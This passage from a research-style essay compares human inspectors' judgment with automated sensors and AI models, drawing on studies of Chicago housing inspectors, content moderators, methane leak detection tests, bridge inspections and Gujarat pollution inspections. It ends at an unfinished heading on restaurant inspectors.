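Bartram traces these sympathies to the inspectors' working-class backgrounds, the inequality they saw around the city, and the culture of the office, where they enjoyed telling colleagues about the bad landlords they had sent to court. Veterans complained that new inspectors cited everything. Newcomers had to learn from the group what was good enough, which resembles Collins's collective tacit knowledge.

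She then tested whether the pattern held across the city by comparing 2,181 small census areas, allowing for the number of complaints in each. Inspectors recorded about 5% fewer violations where the share of homes in small owner-occupied buildings was ten percentage points higher, and about 6% more where the share of rented homes in buildings of five or more units was ten points higher.

These results fit her account, but they would also fit if owner-occupied houses were in better repair. Her only direct measures of condition were overcrowding and missing kitchens, though she also controlled for the age of the buildings. Recorded violations also rose with the share of Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, which she had not expected from the ride-alongs. She suggests three explanations, which her data cannot separate: inspectors may have been biased, minority residents may live in worse housing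 than her data could capture, or inspectors may have ignored how past discrimination limits what owners can afford.

A model trained on such records would learn the inspectors' sympathies along with their knowledge of buildings. Loose wires would be labeled a violation at one building but not at another, and a broken window that an inspector chose to overlook would look the same in the records as a sound one. Even if developers removed the owner's identity from the data, the model might still learn the difference in treatment from the size of the building. Developers would do better to have inspectors label defects separately from their decisions about what to do about them.

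### How the choices backfired

Bartram next looked at rents and house prices. For rents, she compared the two rents for each of 13,290 homes that landlords had let twice between 2010 and 2015. This removes the effect of anything that stays the same about a home, such as its location. She also allowed for rent changes in the surrounding area and for changes in the number of rooms. Ten additional resolved violations were associated with a rent about 5% higher.

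For a building like the one Eddie inspected, the model predicts a rent of $898 if the landlord fixes all 29 violations and $774 if she fixes none. The average home in the data had fewer than one resolved violation, so a prediction for 29 depends on a few unusual buildings. For the extra $124 a month, tenants would get a safe porch and working electricity, but Bartram had no measure of what those are worth to them. Unresolved violations did not significantly lower rents. This suggests that tenants were paying the normal price for neglected apartments, which supports Eddie's view of such landlords.

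To study house prices, she used 7,157 homes that had sold twice over the same years. Ten additional unresolved violations were associated with a price about 3.4% lower, but this estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The effect was clearer among homes that first sold for under $200,000, where her coefficient implies a price about 9% lower. In one of her examples, a building with 26 unresolved violations sells for $625,014 when it could have sold for $683,490. Nick had found those violations but decided not to press the owner, who could not afford the upkeep, because he did not want to "add to her headache".

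The evidence that leniency hurts owners is weaker than the evidence that repairs go with higher rents. Bartram acknowledges that fixing 26 violations might cost more than the $58,000 the owner loses on the sale, and resolved violations did not significantly raise sale prices. Buyers may also have paid less because the porch was collapsing, whether or not the city had a record of it. The figures cover only violations that inspectors recorded. If an inspector ignores a broken window, no record exists to put off a buyer. So leniency may backfire when inspectors record a violation without making the owner fix it, which is common. Inspectors recorded 121,477 violations in 2016, and two years later owners had resolved only 20% of them.

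*Property Markers and the Hassle of Leniency* (Bartram 2023) describes a court where judges rarely fine building owners who are making progress on repairs and often give them more time. Owners who can't afford the repairs keep returning to court, sometimes for years. Meanwhile, the open violations make it harder to sell the building or get a loan against it, which might have paid for the repairs.

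Inspectors knew some of this. Nick let a man with medical problems keep an illegal extension, and said that the record might make it harder for him to sell or get a loan. He thought the owner should decide when to deal with it. He also knew that landlords could pass on the cost of repairs, which he saw as a reason to be strict with them, since they could afford it. In *Stacked Decks*, the book that grew out of the dissertation, Bartram describes inspectors who largely understood that the housing system worked against poor people and people of colour but had little power to change it.

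Inspectors might therefore be good at judging a porch but poor at judging what will help its owner. People who worry about losing inspectors' knowledge usually mean their judgment of physical structures, but much of what Bartram observed was judgment about what would help owners.

### Bargaining for compliance

Inspectors also use leniency as a bargaining tool. For *Building inspectors*, Doerstling (2003) interviewed and observed inspectors in Los Angeles, where he worked part-time as a building contractor. The inspectors called ambiguities in the code the "fudge factor". An inspector could give way on an ambiguous point to get the builder's cooperation on structural stability or fire safety. The inspector had leverage because builders received their money in stages as the work passed inspection, and nobody could move in until he approved the building.

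Supervisors only spot-checked this work, and corruption is a real risk. Authorities arrested a Chicago inspector on corruption charges during Bartram's fieldwork. Doerstling says that Los Angeles escaped substantial damage in the 1994 Northridge earthquake, and takes this as evidence that the city's system worked. That argument is doubtful, because the earthquake caused billions of dollars of damage in the region and revealed a new kind of failure. Engineers later found cracked welds in steel frames of a type they had considered especially safe.

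*Environment and Enforcement* (1984), by Keith Hawkins, helped make bargaining central to the study of regulation. It describes how the officers who controlled water pollution in England worked with a polluting factory's managers over months or years to solve the problem. They seldom prosecuted, and did so mainly after serious incidents or when they considered a firm careless or dishonest.

An officer working this way has to judge whether a manager is telling the truth. If a treatment plant breaks down, the polluted water may look the same whether a pump failed or someone switched it off to save money. The officer has to decide which happened from the manager's explanation, the firm's history and the state of the plant. Following a stain or a smell upstream while it lasts can help him find the source before any laboratory result arrives.

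Even an officer who varies his visits will probably miss waste that a factory releases for an hour at night. A sensor in the pipe could detect it, and the readings would also help him check a manager's story.

Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan's *Going by the Book* (1982) criticised American regulators for enforcing rules too literally. Legislators had reduced inspectors' discretion partly because they feared that inspectors were too friendly with industry. Bardach and Kagan argued that strict enforcement also did harm, because managers cited for trivial violations become resentful, do the minimum and stop volunteering information. A good inspector can overlook small matters in return for real effort on serious ones.

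Automatic penalties would make this kind of bargain harder. If software issues a fine every time a reading exceeds the limit, the inspector has nothing to offer a manager who admits to a different problem that no sensor would detect. A regulator could avoid this by sending the readings to the inspector first and letting her decide how to respond. This would preserve her bargaining power, but it would also leave her able to do favours.

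### Moderators and the queue

Content moderators judge posts, images and videos against a platform's rules. They rely on knowledge that the rules don't contain, although unlike inspectors they cannot smell a leak or walk around the back of a building. They need to know the language of a post, what its audience will take it to mean, and current slang. For example, some users write "unalive" instead of "kill" to avoid filters, and a moderator who doesn't know the word may miss a threat.

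A moderator may also notice a pattern visible only across many posts, such as the same odd phrase appearing in 20 of them. This is useful only if she can tell someone who can change the rules. Sarah T. Roberts interviewed moderators for *Behind the Screen* (2019), including contract workers at a large Silicon Valley company who met its policy staff every week. One contractor objected repeatedly that the rules did not treat blackface as hate speech by default. The policy staff listened to him but never changed the rule, so his judgment had no effect on it even without automation.

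Many moderators have even less influence. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter about misinformation, mentions allegations of punishing performance targets among contractors in poorer countries. It also quotes a former Facebook moderator, who said that moderators must watch a disturbing video to the end and work out exactly where it breaks a policy. A moderator with targets to meet has little reason to stop and report a problem that no policy covers. The employer was already making little use of such a moderator's judgment, so switching to an AI reviewer may lose less of it than replacing an inspector like Eddie would.

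The trauma of moderating content is also a strong reason to automate it, one that hardly applies to inspecting porches. Moderators have described watching beheadings, child sexual abuse and people being skinned alive. According to RMIT, 140 former moderators at one consultancy were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Some employers let moderators blur images or remove the colour, but an Australian study questioned how well this works. Sparing people this experience could justify using an AI reviewer even if it made somewhat more mistakes.

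The work can harm a moderator's judgment as well as her health. RMIT reports that some moderators at another firm were pushed towards extreme views by the misinformation and hate speech they read every day. A moderator who believes a conspiracy theory is unlikely to judge posts about it well, so long experience, which usually counts in an inspector's favour, could make some moderators worse at their work.

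Automation doesn't remove all of the harm, because people still have to look at the material to label it for training AI models. *Time* magazine found in 2023 that contractors in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labeling some of the most extreme content used to train an earlier version of ChatGPT. Still, one label can help a model classify many later posts, so fewer people may need to see such material as platforms cut their moderation staff.

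It is less clear which tasks people should keep. RMIT says that AI still has trouble with context, such as telling violent propaganda from news. People may also be better at recognizing new slang, since a model may have no examples of it. However, software that processes millions of posts could detect a sudden rise in an unfamiliar phrase long before any one moderator had seen it often enough to notice a pattern. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wants AI to take over areas where offenders constantly change their tactics, such as drug sales and scams, but this is only a plan, and the company would save money by carrying it out. The interviews with moderators do not settle the question either, because they contain no count of the trends that moderators spotted or missed.

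### Whether the judgments were right

Fieldwork is good at showing how inspectors reach a judgment, but it seldom shows whether the judgment was correct. It can also make inspectors look more perceptive than they are. When Eddie points out the drapes in a boarded-up house, the researcher writes it down, but if he misses a cracked beam, she can record that only if she notices the beam herself. Inspectors may also take more care, or explain themselves more generously, when a researcher is in the car.

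Each of the five tasks of inspection would need a different kind of check.

| Task | A judgment from the fieldwork | What could show whether it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | Malcolm suspects that developers file complaints to push owners into selling | Who complained, and who later bought the buildings |
| Perceiving | Eddie says that a boarded-up house is occupied | A knock at the door |
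| Interpreting | Nick blames a collision for a cracked garage wall | An engineer's examination |
| Deciding what to do | Inspectors overlook broken windows at a poor owner's house | Later injuries and repairs, compared with similar houses where inspectors were strict |
| Dealing with people | A pollution officer believes a manager's account of a spill | The plant's own records from that day |

The check on deciding is the hardest to carry out. Inspectors are lenient with some kinds of owner and strict with others, so a simple comparison of lenient and strict cases would confuse the effect of leniency with differences between the houses. A city could reduce this bias by choosing at random which minor violations to enforce.

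The fieldwork also contains very little about novel failures. Chicago's inspectors argued over porches, wires and smoke detectors, all of which the code already covered. The closest example of a novel failure is a set of new luxury apartments where Bill kept finding bedrooms without outside windows. He said developers across the North Side were converting old buildings this way. But the code already had rules on light and ventilation, and he expected his supervisor to tell him not to cite the owner because tenants had moved in.

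## Controlled tests of people and sensors on the same defects

Bartram could record what Chicago's inspectors noticed, but she usually could not tell what they had missed. Controlled tests show what was missed because the testers create the defects, or already know where they are, and can count how many each inspector or instrument finds. Gas leaks are especially convenient to test because an engineer can open a valve, meter the flow and close the valve an hour later, so much of the best evidence comes from deliberate releases of methane.

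### Why a gas camera needs a good operator

Methane is invisible, so surveyors at oil and gas sites look for leaks with an optical gas imaging camera. *Toward Effective Monitoring of Diffuse VOC Emissions* explains that this infrared camera has a filter matched to the wavelengths the gas absorbs, and shows escaping gas as a cloud. The cloud is visible only if it contrasts with the background. Gas looks dark against a warmer background, because it absorbs some of the background's heat radiation, and bright against a colder one, as a clear sky usually is. If the gas and the background are the same temperature, even a large leak can't be seen.

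*Detection Limits of Optical Gas Imaging* (Zeng and Morris, 2020) lists this temperature difference, the type of gas and the distance among the factors that limit what a camera can detect. Operators cannot change the gas or the weather, but they choose where to stand, which determines both the distance and the background.

Ravikumar, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Good versus Good Enough?*, measured how much distance matters. They put a camera on a tripod and aimed it at known leak points. For a 90% chance of detection, the leak had to release

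r = 1.845 × d^1.975

grams of gas an hour, where d is the distance in metres. The exponent is close to 2, so standing twice as far away roughly quadruples the smallest leak that the camera can reliably show. At 2.7 metres that leak is about 13 grams an hour, and at 6 metres it is about 63.

### Thirty-nine surveyors in Colorado

Working surveyors have to find leaks without knowing where they are. In *Detection Limits of Optical Gas Imaging for Natural Gas Leak Detection*, Zimmerle, Vaughn and colleagues (2020) tested how well they do this at Colorado State University's Methane Emissions Technology Evaluation Center (METEC). The site has real wellheads, separators and tanks that are no longer used in gas production. Hidden tubing releases metered amounts of methane from places where such equipment tends to leak.

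The 39 surveyors came from 13 oil and gas operators, 3 survey companies and 8 regulatory groups, according to METEC's *OGI Efficacy*. They brought their own cameras and followed their usual procedures. The staff set up one pattern of leaks and left it in place while the teams took turns surveying it. The tests covered more than 1,400 leak points, plus 70 checks with no leak.

Surveyors from operators and contractors who had surveyed more than 551 sites found 1.7 times as many leaks as those who had surveyed fewer. In Zimmerle's slides on the study, which group the surveyors slightly differently, company surveyors with at least 700 earlier surveys found 75% of the leaks, those with 200 or fewer found 45%, and regulators' surveyors found 49%. The difference was fairly consistent between individuals. Of the surveyors charted in the slides, 11 of the 12 highly experienced ones found more than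 60% of the leaks, compared with 3 of the 10 inexperienced ones.

Even the best surveyors did much worse than the camera on its tripod. The experienced group needed a leak of about 130 grams an hour to have a 90% chance of finding it, ten times the tripod figure for the same distance. The regulators needed a leak about 40 times as large. Some of this gap comes from more variable weather in the later study and from the gas, which was mostly pure methane and harder to see than the market gas in the tripod tests. But the surveyors also had to search for the leaks, and a camera's specifications do not include the chance that its operator never points it at the leak.

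The regulators and company surveyors differed in more than experience. The regulators stayed outside the low walls around the tanks and did not open equipment, whereas company surveyors could climb the catwalks and look inside. The regulators had one advantage: about half of their tests used gas with a smell added, compared with 4% of the company teams' tests. Neither difference explains why experienced company surveyors beat inexperienced ones. Selection might explain it, since people who are bad at finding leaks may leave the job long before completing 551 surveys. The study compared surveyors who already differed in experience, so it cannot show how much a given surveyor improves with practice.

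### Pace, viewpoint and teaching

The experienced surveyors worked at a different pace from the others, seldom spending less than two minutes on a large piece of equipment. METEC says that they "intuitively know when to slow down". Rushing also reduced their detection rate less than it did for inexperienced surveyors and regulators, whose rate fell significantly when they spent under two minutes on a piece of equipment.

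Experienced surveyors also chose better backgrounds. Many parts that can leak are below eye level, so a surveyor naturally looks at them against the ground, where gas is harder to see. Among smaller leaks, experienced surveyors found 75% of those they viewed against the sky and 65% of those against the ground. Inexperienced surveyors found 46% and 29%. The experienced surveyors apparently made up for a poor background by looking at the same part from several angles.

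Experienced surveyors did not find more leaks simply by reporting more suspected leaks. On equipment pads that had leaks, they raised false alarms in 9 of 490 tests, compared with 1 of 453 for inexperienced surveyors and 9 of 89 for complete novices.

This skill began as tacit knowledge, but researchers have put at least part of it into words. *The Performance of Optical Gas Imaging for Leak Detection* (2019), a conference abstract on the same tests, draws on the surveyors' video to suggest that experienced operators have an intuitive feel for angles that maximise contrast. It recommends that survey procedures include viewing each part against several contrasting backgrounds. A novice can follow that rule on the first day, but knowing when to slow down is harder to write into a rule. A minimum of two minutes per machine would slow everyone down, and surveyors would still have to judge which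 machines need five.

METEC has since developed a course in which trainees search for planted leaks and find out immediately what they missed. Ordinary surveys rarely give this feedback, which Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition. Training a random half of a group of novices and then testing everyone would show how many of the 551 surveys a good course could replace.

Some of the surveyors' beliefs about wind were doubtful. Seventeen of the 39 named a wind speed above which they thought surveying was pointless, but their limits ranged from 4.5 to 16 metres a second, so they cannot all be right. In winds above 9 metres a second, surveyors still found 51% of the leaks, about the same as in calmer weather. However, the 2019 abstract reported that detection fell as wind rose, so wind may well matter.

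Software can now do part of the surveyor's job of spotting leaks. Martinez, in *Development of a plume identification algorithm for optical gas imaging*, worked on finding plumes in camera video without a person. *Automated Detection of Methane Leaks* tested an image model on laboratory leaks as small as 30 millilitres a minute, or about 1.2 grams an hour. Its average precision, a score with a maximum of 1 that falls with missed leaks and false alarms, was between 0.96 and 0.98. The model may spot plumes better than a tired surveyor. But it works on video for which someone has already chosen the distance, angle and background, and those choices were a large part of what the experienced surveyors did well.

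### Monitors, drones and handheld cameras

Fixed monitors work without an operator to aim them. Some scan a site with a laser or camera. Others are networks of point sensors that measure methane in the air at a few places, and software combines these readings with wind data to work out whether there is a leak and where. *Controlled Testing of Next Generation Leak Detection and Quantification Solutions* (Ilonze, 2025) reports tests of 16 fixed monitors at METEC, each lasting at least 11 weeks, and of 12 systems that people carry, drive or fly around a site.

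| Type of system | Leak it finds 90% of the time (kg an hour) | Releases missed | Reports that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 fixed monitors | 1.3 to 64.4; no estimate for three | 12% to 99.7% | 0% to 83% |
| 4 vehicle or drone systems | Too high to estimate | 20% to 49% | 19% to 50% |
| 4 handheld gas cameras | 0.07 to 0.54 | 6% to 25% | 0% to 4% |
| 4 other handheld detectors | 0.01 to 1.31 | 7% to 31% | 5% to 36% |

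The groups did not face identical leaks. The fixed monitors were tested on releases of up to 7.1 kilograms an hour and the others on releases of up to 2.1, and some of the vehicle and drone systems may be designed to find leaks larger than 2.1 kilograms an hour. The companies that sold the handheld cameras also supplied the operators, who were probably very experienced. These operators could hear and smell some of the leaks at close range, which a driver or a drone pilot at the edge of the site could not.

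The spread among the fixed monitors matters more than their average. The most sensitive one missed only 12% of releases, but 83% of its reports were false. About a quarter of those false reports came when there was no release, and the rest were extra reports during a real one, such as reports of a second source that did not exist. Another monitor made no false reports but missed 76% of releases. Only two of the 16 monitors kept both misses and false reports below 40% and also reached a 90% detection rate at some release size in the test.

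Handheld cameras were also better at showing where to send the repair crew. They identified the right piece of equipment in 93% to 98.5% of reports, compared with 32% to 63% for vehicles and drones. Vehicles and drones were generally faster. Ilonze therefore suggests using monitors, vehicles and drones to narrow the search, then sending people with handheld equipment to finish it.

Fixed monitors also keep measuring between inspections, an advantage these percentages leave out. Suppose a surveyor visits every 90 days and a stuck valve releases 10 kilograms of gas an hour. On average the leak will start 45 days before the next visit, so 10,800 kilograms will escape before anyone looks. A monitor that raises the alarm after two days would cut this to 480. But if the monitor has replaced the surveyor and cannot detect a leak of 0.2 kilograms an hour, that leak will release 1,752 kilograms in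 a year. In this invented example, catching the stuck valve early saves about as much gas as six of the undetected leaks would release in a year.

The calculation favours monitors where a few large failures release most of the gas, and surveyors where small leaks are common. Small leaks are numerous, and fewer than a tenth of the leaks in three field studies were large enough for even the most sensitive monitor in Ilonze's tests to find 90% of the time. Smaller leaks can still set off alerts, but less reliably. When Ilonze simulated 456 leaks from one of those studies, six of the monitors found between 30% and 87% of them.

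The continuous monitors also had downtime. Only 10 of the 16 worked for at least 90% of the time they were installed, and the worst worked for 45%.

### The same kind of sensors at working sites

METEC's equipment releases only the gas that testers put through it, whereas working sites have engines, vents and heaters that release methane all day. In 2022 and 2023, Day, Emerson and colleagues took a portable release rig to 11 working sites where operators had installed seven commercial sensor networks (*Point Sensor Networks Struggle to Detect and Quantify Short Controlled Releases*, 2024). They made 165 releases of between 0.2 and 24.1 kilograms an hour. They had planned smaller releases but raised the rates when the first ones produced no clear detections.

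Four of the networks estimated how much gas the whole site was emitting. While the team was releasing gas, three of them reported zero 38%, 62% and 86% of the time. The fourth never reported zero, but none of the four networks' estimates clearly rose and fell with the size of the release. All four did much worse than METEC's tests had suggested.

Day and colleagues examined the raw readings to find where information was lost. Of the readings from sensors downwind of a release, 5% were clearly above normal, compared with 1% from the other sensors. Some gas therefore reached the sensors, but the signal was weak and the software failed to detect it. The networks also had fewer sensors per acre than at METEC, and a plume could drift between two sensors without touching either. In many cases, the operators had little guidance beyond advice such as putting sensors at the corners of the site.

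The releases averaged 68 minutes, and a leak that lasts for weeks gives the wind many more chances to carry gas to a sensor. This is a reasonable defence of the networks, but it does not explain the difference from METEC, where most releases also lasted less than four hours.

A more recent test had much better results. In *Controlled release testing of commercially available methane emission measurement technologies*, McManemin, Juéry and colleagues (2026) tested eight commercial systems at a TotalEnergies site in France in 2024. Three were fixed on the ground, four flew on drones and one was a satellite constellation. The fixed and drone systems each found more than 80% of their releases, and only they detected any of less than 1 kilogram an hour. No system raised more than one false alarm. Clouds and rain spoiled 11 of the satellites' 12 measurements.

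However, the participants knew when each release started and stopped, which McManemin and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the detection results. A team that knows gas may be escaping between 10:00 and 10:45 only has to decide whether the readings in that window look higher than those before it. A monitor at a working site has to check for leaks continuously, all year, so even a small chance of error at each check adds up to many false alarms. The French results show that sensors and software can detect small leaks when the release times are known. Day's results are a better guide to performance when the times are unknown, although the products may have improved since.

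### A landfill survey without the surveyor's judgment

In one recent test, people did far worse than machines. Landfill technicians check for methane by walking back and forth over the surface with a handheld detector. FluxLab, a research group at St. Francis Xavier University, tested this method and several others at a closed landfill in Ontario (FluxLab and Abichou, 2026, *SIMFLEX-Landfill Methane Controlled-Release Study*). The walking surveys covered 15 active sources, each releasing between 4.6 and 53 kilograms an hour. These leaks were much larger than the ones the Colorado surveyors were looking for, which were measured in grams.

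At the regulatory threshold of 500 parts per million, the walking surveys found none of the 15 sources. At a threshold of 200, they found one, and false alarms rose from 18 to 45. Two drone systems with downward-pointing lasers found 88% and 100% of the sources in their own trials, with no false alarms.

But the technician had to stay on a grid of lines 30 metres apart and could not follow clues. Surveyors following landfill regulations also check places such as patches of dead vegetation, and they can turn towards a smell or a hiss. Many of the "false alarms" were readings of methane more than 15 metres from any source, which a surveyor with time and skill might have traced upwind. The failure was therefore in the written procedure, carried out without a surveyor's discretion. FluxLab and Abichou concluded that success in real surveys would depend largely on experience and the senses, but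 they did not test a surveyor who was free to use them, so the test does not show how many of the 15 sources such a surveyor would have found.

The grid explains much of the failure. In the researchers' computer model, walking surveys could reliably find leaks below 15 kilograms an hour only if the walking lines were no more than 15 metres apart and the threshold was 100 parts per million or lower. However skilled, walkers cannot check off-limits ground, such as the area where trucks are dumping new waste. *Most Landfill Methane Emissions Escape Detection in EPA21 Surface Emission Monitoring Surveys* measured ten landfills and estimated that walking surveys could cover 67% of the emissions at closed sites but only 17% at open ones.

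The drones had been just as poor a year earlier. In 2023, about 80% of their reports were false, and one system needed a leak of 102 kilograms an hour for a 90% chance of detection. By 2024 both teams had moved their flight paths closer together, and one had fitted a stabilised sensor and stopped using fixed thresholds. The other improved with the same sensor. The Environmental Research & Education Foundation, which set up the programme, concluded from four rounds of landfill tests that differences between technologies came less from hardware than from how people deployed them and processed the data (its summary also mentions quality checks). So some of the judgment that automation takes from inspectors moves to the people who plan the flights and tune the software. They also need good feedback, which these drone teams got from the 2023 test.

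### How far bridge inspectors disagree

Bridge inspectors have a harder job, because they have to grade a structure's condition as well as find defects. In the Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten inspection tasks on seven test bridges, with the same instructions and tools. American inspectors rate the main parts of a bridge from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent), and the same part received as many as five different ratings.

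About 68% of ratings were within one point of the average for that part, and 95% were within two. *Routine Highway Bridge Inspection Condition Documentation Accuracy and Reliability* also gives the 95% figure. For a part with an average rating of 5, most ratings fall between 3, which counts as poor under current federal categories, and 7, which counts as good.

This makes it hard to tell whether a bridge is getting worse. If one inspector's ratings typically differ from the average by about a point, two independent inspectors' ratings will typically differ from each other by about 1.4 points (√2 × 1). If a bridge's rating drops from 6 to 5, the bridge may have deteriorated, or the second inspector may have been stricter.

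The results correlated with the inspectors' eyesight, their fear of traffic, the light and how rushed they were, so some of the variation had little to do with knowledge of bridges. The study also concluded that inspectors using only their eyes were unlikely to find the specific defects that detailed inspections are meant to detect.

Drone photographs and image models could reduce this variation. An inspector can study photographs at a desk, away from traffic, and a model can give the same photograph the same rating every time. But a developer who trains the model on inspectors' ratings must choose whose ratings to use. Averaging the ratings of four independent inspectors would halve the random variation, but it would not correct a mistake that all four make, such as overlooking a crack too fine to see. A test that scores the model by its agreement with one inspector may also mark the model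 wrong when the inspector was wrong. The gas tests avoid this problem because a flow meter provides the right answer. A bridge test could avoid it by using parts with cracks that the testers have already located and measured another way, such as with ultrasound.

### Defects that nobody planted

Controlled tests are also artificial in ways that affect people and sensors differently. Surveyors at METEC knew there would be leaks, and Zimmerle noticed that many became competitive about finding them. On an ordinary day, a surveyor may check hundreds of parts that are all sound, and Bainbridge's work on dull monitoring tasks suggests that attention will drift. Boredom doesn't affect sensors, but the lack of other methane at the site helps them. *Methane Quantification Performance of the Quantitative Optical Gas Imaging (QOGI) System* adds that METEC's equipment is not hot or pressurised and lacks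 the noise and vibration of a working plant. Day's team showed how much the sensors' results can change in the field, but nobody has checked the surveyors' 75% in a comparable way.

A more basic limitation is that every planted leak was a known failure. A surveyor walking round a tank might also notice a corroded support or a valve fitted backwards, but the score counted only gas leaks. If a monitor at a test site reports a real leak that the testers do not know about, it even counts as a false alarm. Day's team decided not to count false alarms at working sites because an unexpected reading might have been a genuine leak from the plant.

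During the French tests, a faulty wind sensor on the Aeromon drone gave readings that were too low, which made the company underestimate the leaks. Another company also underestimated them because its wind gauge stood in a sheltered spot. Both companies found the problem only after they had submitted their estimates and the organisers had revealed the true release rates. At a working site nobody knows the true rate, so such a fault could continue for much longer.

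Testers can simulate a novel failure more closely by planting a type of defect without telling the inspectors or the software's developers. For example, they could place a few cracked supports among the gas leaks, ask the surveyors to look for leaks without mentioning the supports, and record who reports the cracks. Gas sensors would miss the cracks. Surveyors might miss them too, because people concentrating on one thing often overlook another in plain sight.

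## Field experiments on who chooses what to inspect

In the controlled tests, the organisers had already chosen the site, and the surveyors only had to find the leaks. An agency with thousands of factories and few inspectors must first decide which factories to visit. If inspectors know things about those factories that no database contains, their choices should beat random selection or an algorithm. Several governments have let economists test this by assigning some inspections at random or by software.

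### Extra visits by lottery in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates more than 20,000 plants in western India, and its regional officers decide which ones to inspect. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board on an experiment covering 960 plants with high pollution potential, almost half of them in textiles. For two years from 2009, the officers chose inspections as usual at half of the plants. The other half also received extra visits assigned by lottery.

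According to a draft of the paper by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014), each plant in the lottery group was guaranteed one extra visit a year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the other three quarters. New teams of one engineer and one scientist received a random list of plants every morning. Their reports went into the same files as any others, and the officials who decided on penalties did not know which plants were in which group.

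The lottery group received 3.24 visits a year and the ordinary group 1.40. Inspectors found about twice as many plants over the legal limit in the lottery group and issued more than twice as many citations, but orders to close a plant or install equipment did not clearly increase. When independent engineers measured pollution at the end, 61% of readings in the ordinary group met the standard. The extra visits had raised compliance by only 3.6 percentage points, which was borderline statistically significant. Average pollution did not fall significantly.

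The board reserved its harshest penalties for plants that exceeded a limit at least fivefold. In the first year, inspectors found 35 such plants in the lottery group and 33 in the ordinary group, even though the lottery group received more than twice as many visits. This suggests that the officers were already sending teams to most of the plants where a routine visit would find such a violation.

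But the experiment had changed both the number of visits and who chose them. To separate the two effects, the researchers needed a model of how plants respond to inspection.

### From visits to pollution

The model, set out in the *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018), describes a plant's pollution P as

log P = a + s + h − 0.74 × R.

Here a depends on the plant's recorded characteristics, such as its region. The term s is what the board can tell about the plant beyond those characteristics, and h is what it cannot. R is 1 if the plant runs its pollution-control equipment and 0 otherwise. The estimate of 0.74 means running the equipment cuts pollution by about half.

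A plant runs the equipment if

cost of running it < visits × (expected penalty if dirty − expected penalty if clean).

The researchers estimated the penalties from about 10,000 recorded dealings between the board and the plants. The records do not give the profit a plant loses when the board shuts it down, but they show when plants paid for equipment to avoid further trouble. The researchers used those choices to infer roughly how much the plants expected a closure to cost.

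The officers' choices can depend on a and s but not on h, which they do not know. If they knew nothing beyond the recorded characteristics, a plant dirtier than its characteristics suggested would get no more visits than any other. How closely visits follow this unexplained pollution is therefore a measure of how much more the officers know. The lottery was needed to estimate the effect of a visit, because dirty plants normally get more visits, which can make inspections look useless or even harmful.

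The researchers used these estimates to compare the officers' visits with the same number of visits to plants chosen at random, and found that the officers' visits cut pollution three times as much. The officers visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times.

Uneven visits can work better because a few visits may not be enough to change a plant's behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that running the equipment costs $6,000 a year and each visit adds $1,500 to the penalties a dirty plant can expect. Two visits add only $3,000, so the plant leaves the equipment off, but five add $7,500, which is enough to make it turn the equipment on. An agency that visits every plant twice may therefore change nobody's behaviour. Some of the officers' threefold advantage may come from concentrating their visits, not just from knowing which plants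 were dirty.

The 2014 draft measured the value of discretion by what inspections cost the plants, not by pollution avoided, as in the later threefold figure. It estimated that the average inspection cost a plant $2,650 in penalties and equipment in the ordinary group, about twice the $1,340 in the lottery group. Both comparisons favour the officers, but the threefold figure comes from a simulation, so it depends on whether plants weigh costs and penalties as the model assumes.

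### How much the officers knew

A comparison in the supplement tests the officers' knowledge without relying on the model. The independent engineers never gave their final readings to the board, but plants in the ordinary group with higher pollution readings still received more inspections over the next year. Plants at five or more times the limit got about 0.67 more visits than plants that met it, compared with an average of 1.4 visits, after adjusting for the plants' characteristics, recent penalties and the board's own latest pollution readings.

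The officers were apparently using information that the board's measurements did not contain, perhaps a team's impression of a badly kept yard or a complaint from a neighbour. A complaint is easy to put in a database, so the result does not prove that the knowledge was tacit. It does mean that an algorithm using only past readings would have missed something.

The officers' information was still poor. In the model, the standard deviations of s and h are 0.111 and 0.866, which give variances of 0.012 and 0.750. The officers could therefore see only about 1.6% of the variation in pollution that recorded characteristics left unexplained. Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

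The final survey also suggests that the officers missed many extreme polluters. Among plants that had received neither extra inspections nor a separate reform of their audits, about 7% of readings were more than five times the limit. The engineers took about five readings per plant, so more than 7% of plants could easily have had a reading that high. During the first year, the board's inspectors had caught 33 of the 480 plants in the ordinary group, or about 7%.

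In the researchers' simulations, a regulator that knew little did best by visiting the same few plants repeatedly. A better-informed regulator spread its visits more widely and reached moderately dirty plants that could clean up cheaply. Continuous monitors might supply some of the missing information, and the officers' concentrated pattern of visits would then no longer be the best one.

### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

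Inspectors may also know about a violation and not report it. Since a court order in 1996, some of Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2019) reports that, under this arrangement, the readings auditors submitted clustered just below the legal limit.

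*Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Pande and Ryan, 2023) summarises a reform that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested at 233 of 473 plants. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other teams went back to check some of their readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the checks. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the highest readings.

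Auditors in both groups could presumably use the equipment, so the reform probably changed their honesty more than their skill. Their old reports may therefore be a poor record of what they knew. If an agency replaced the auditors with a model trained on those reports, the model would learn to predict readings just below the limit. The reform combined random assignment, central pay and checks, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

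Instruments can still give false results if the people who operate them have a reason to cheat. Pande and Ryan describe a study by Oliva of exhaust tests in Mexico City, where testing centres passed dirty old cars by connecting the machine to a cleaner car. Oliva found the fraud because supposedly different cars, tested one after another, had very similar results. About 10% of tests on cars at least ten years old were fraudulent.

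Some Gujarat plants received both the audit reform and the extra inspections, but the second measure seemed to add nothing to the first measure's effect on pollution. The 2014 draft calls the size of this result puzzling, but offers as one explanation that the board learns little from an honest audit that it has not already learned from an inspection. If so, inspectors' visits are less useful to an agency that already has reliable readings from elsewhere, at least for the pollutants those readings cover.

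### Restaurant inspectors and their rankings

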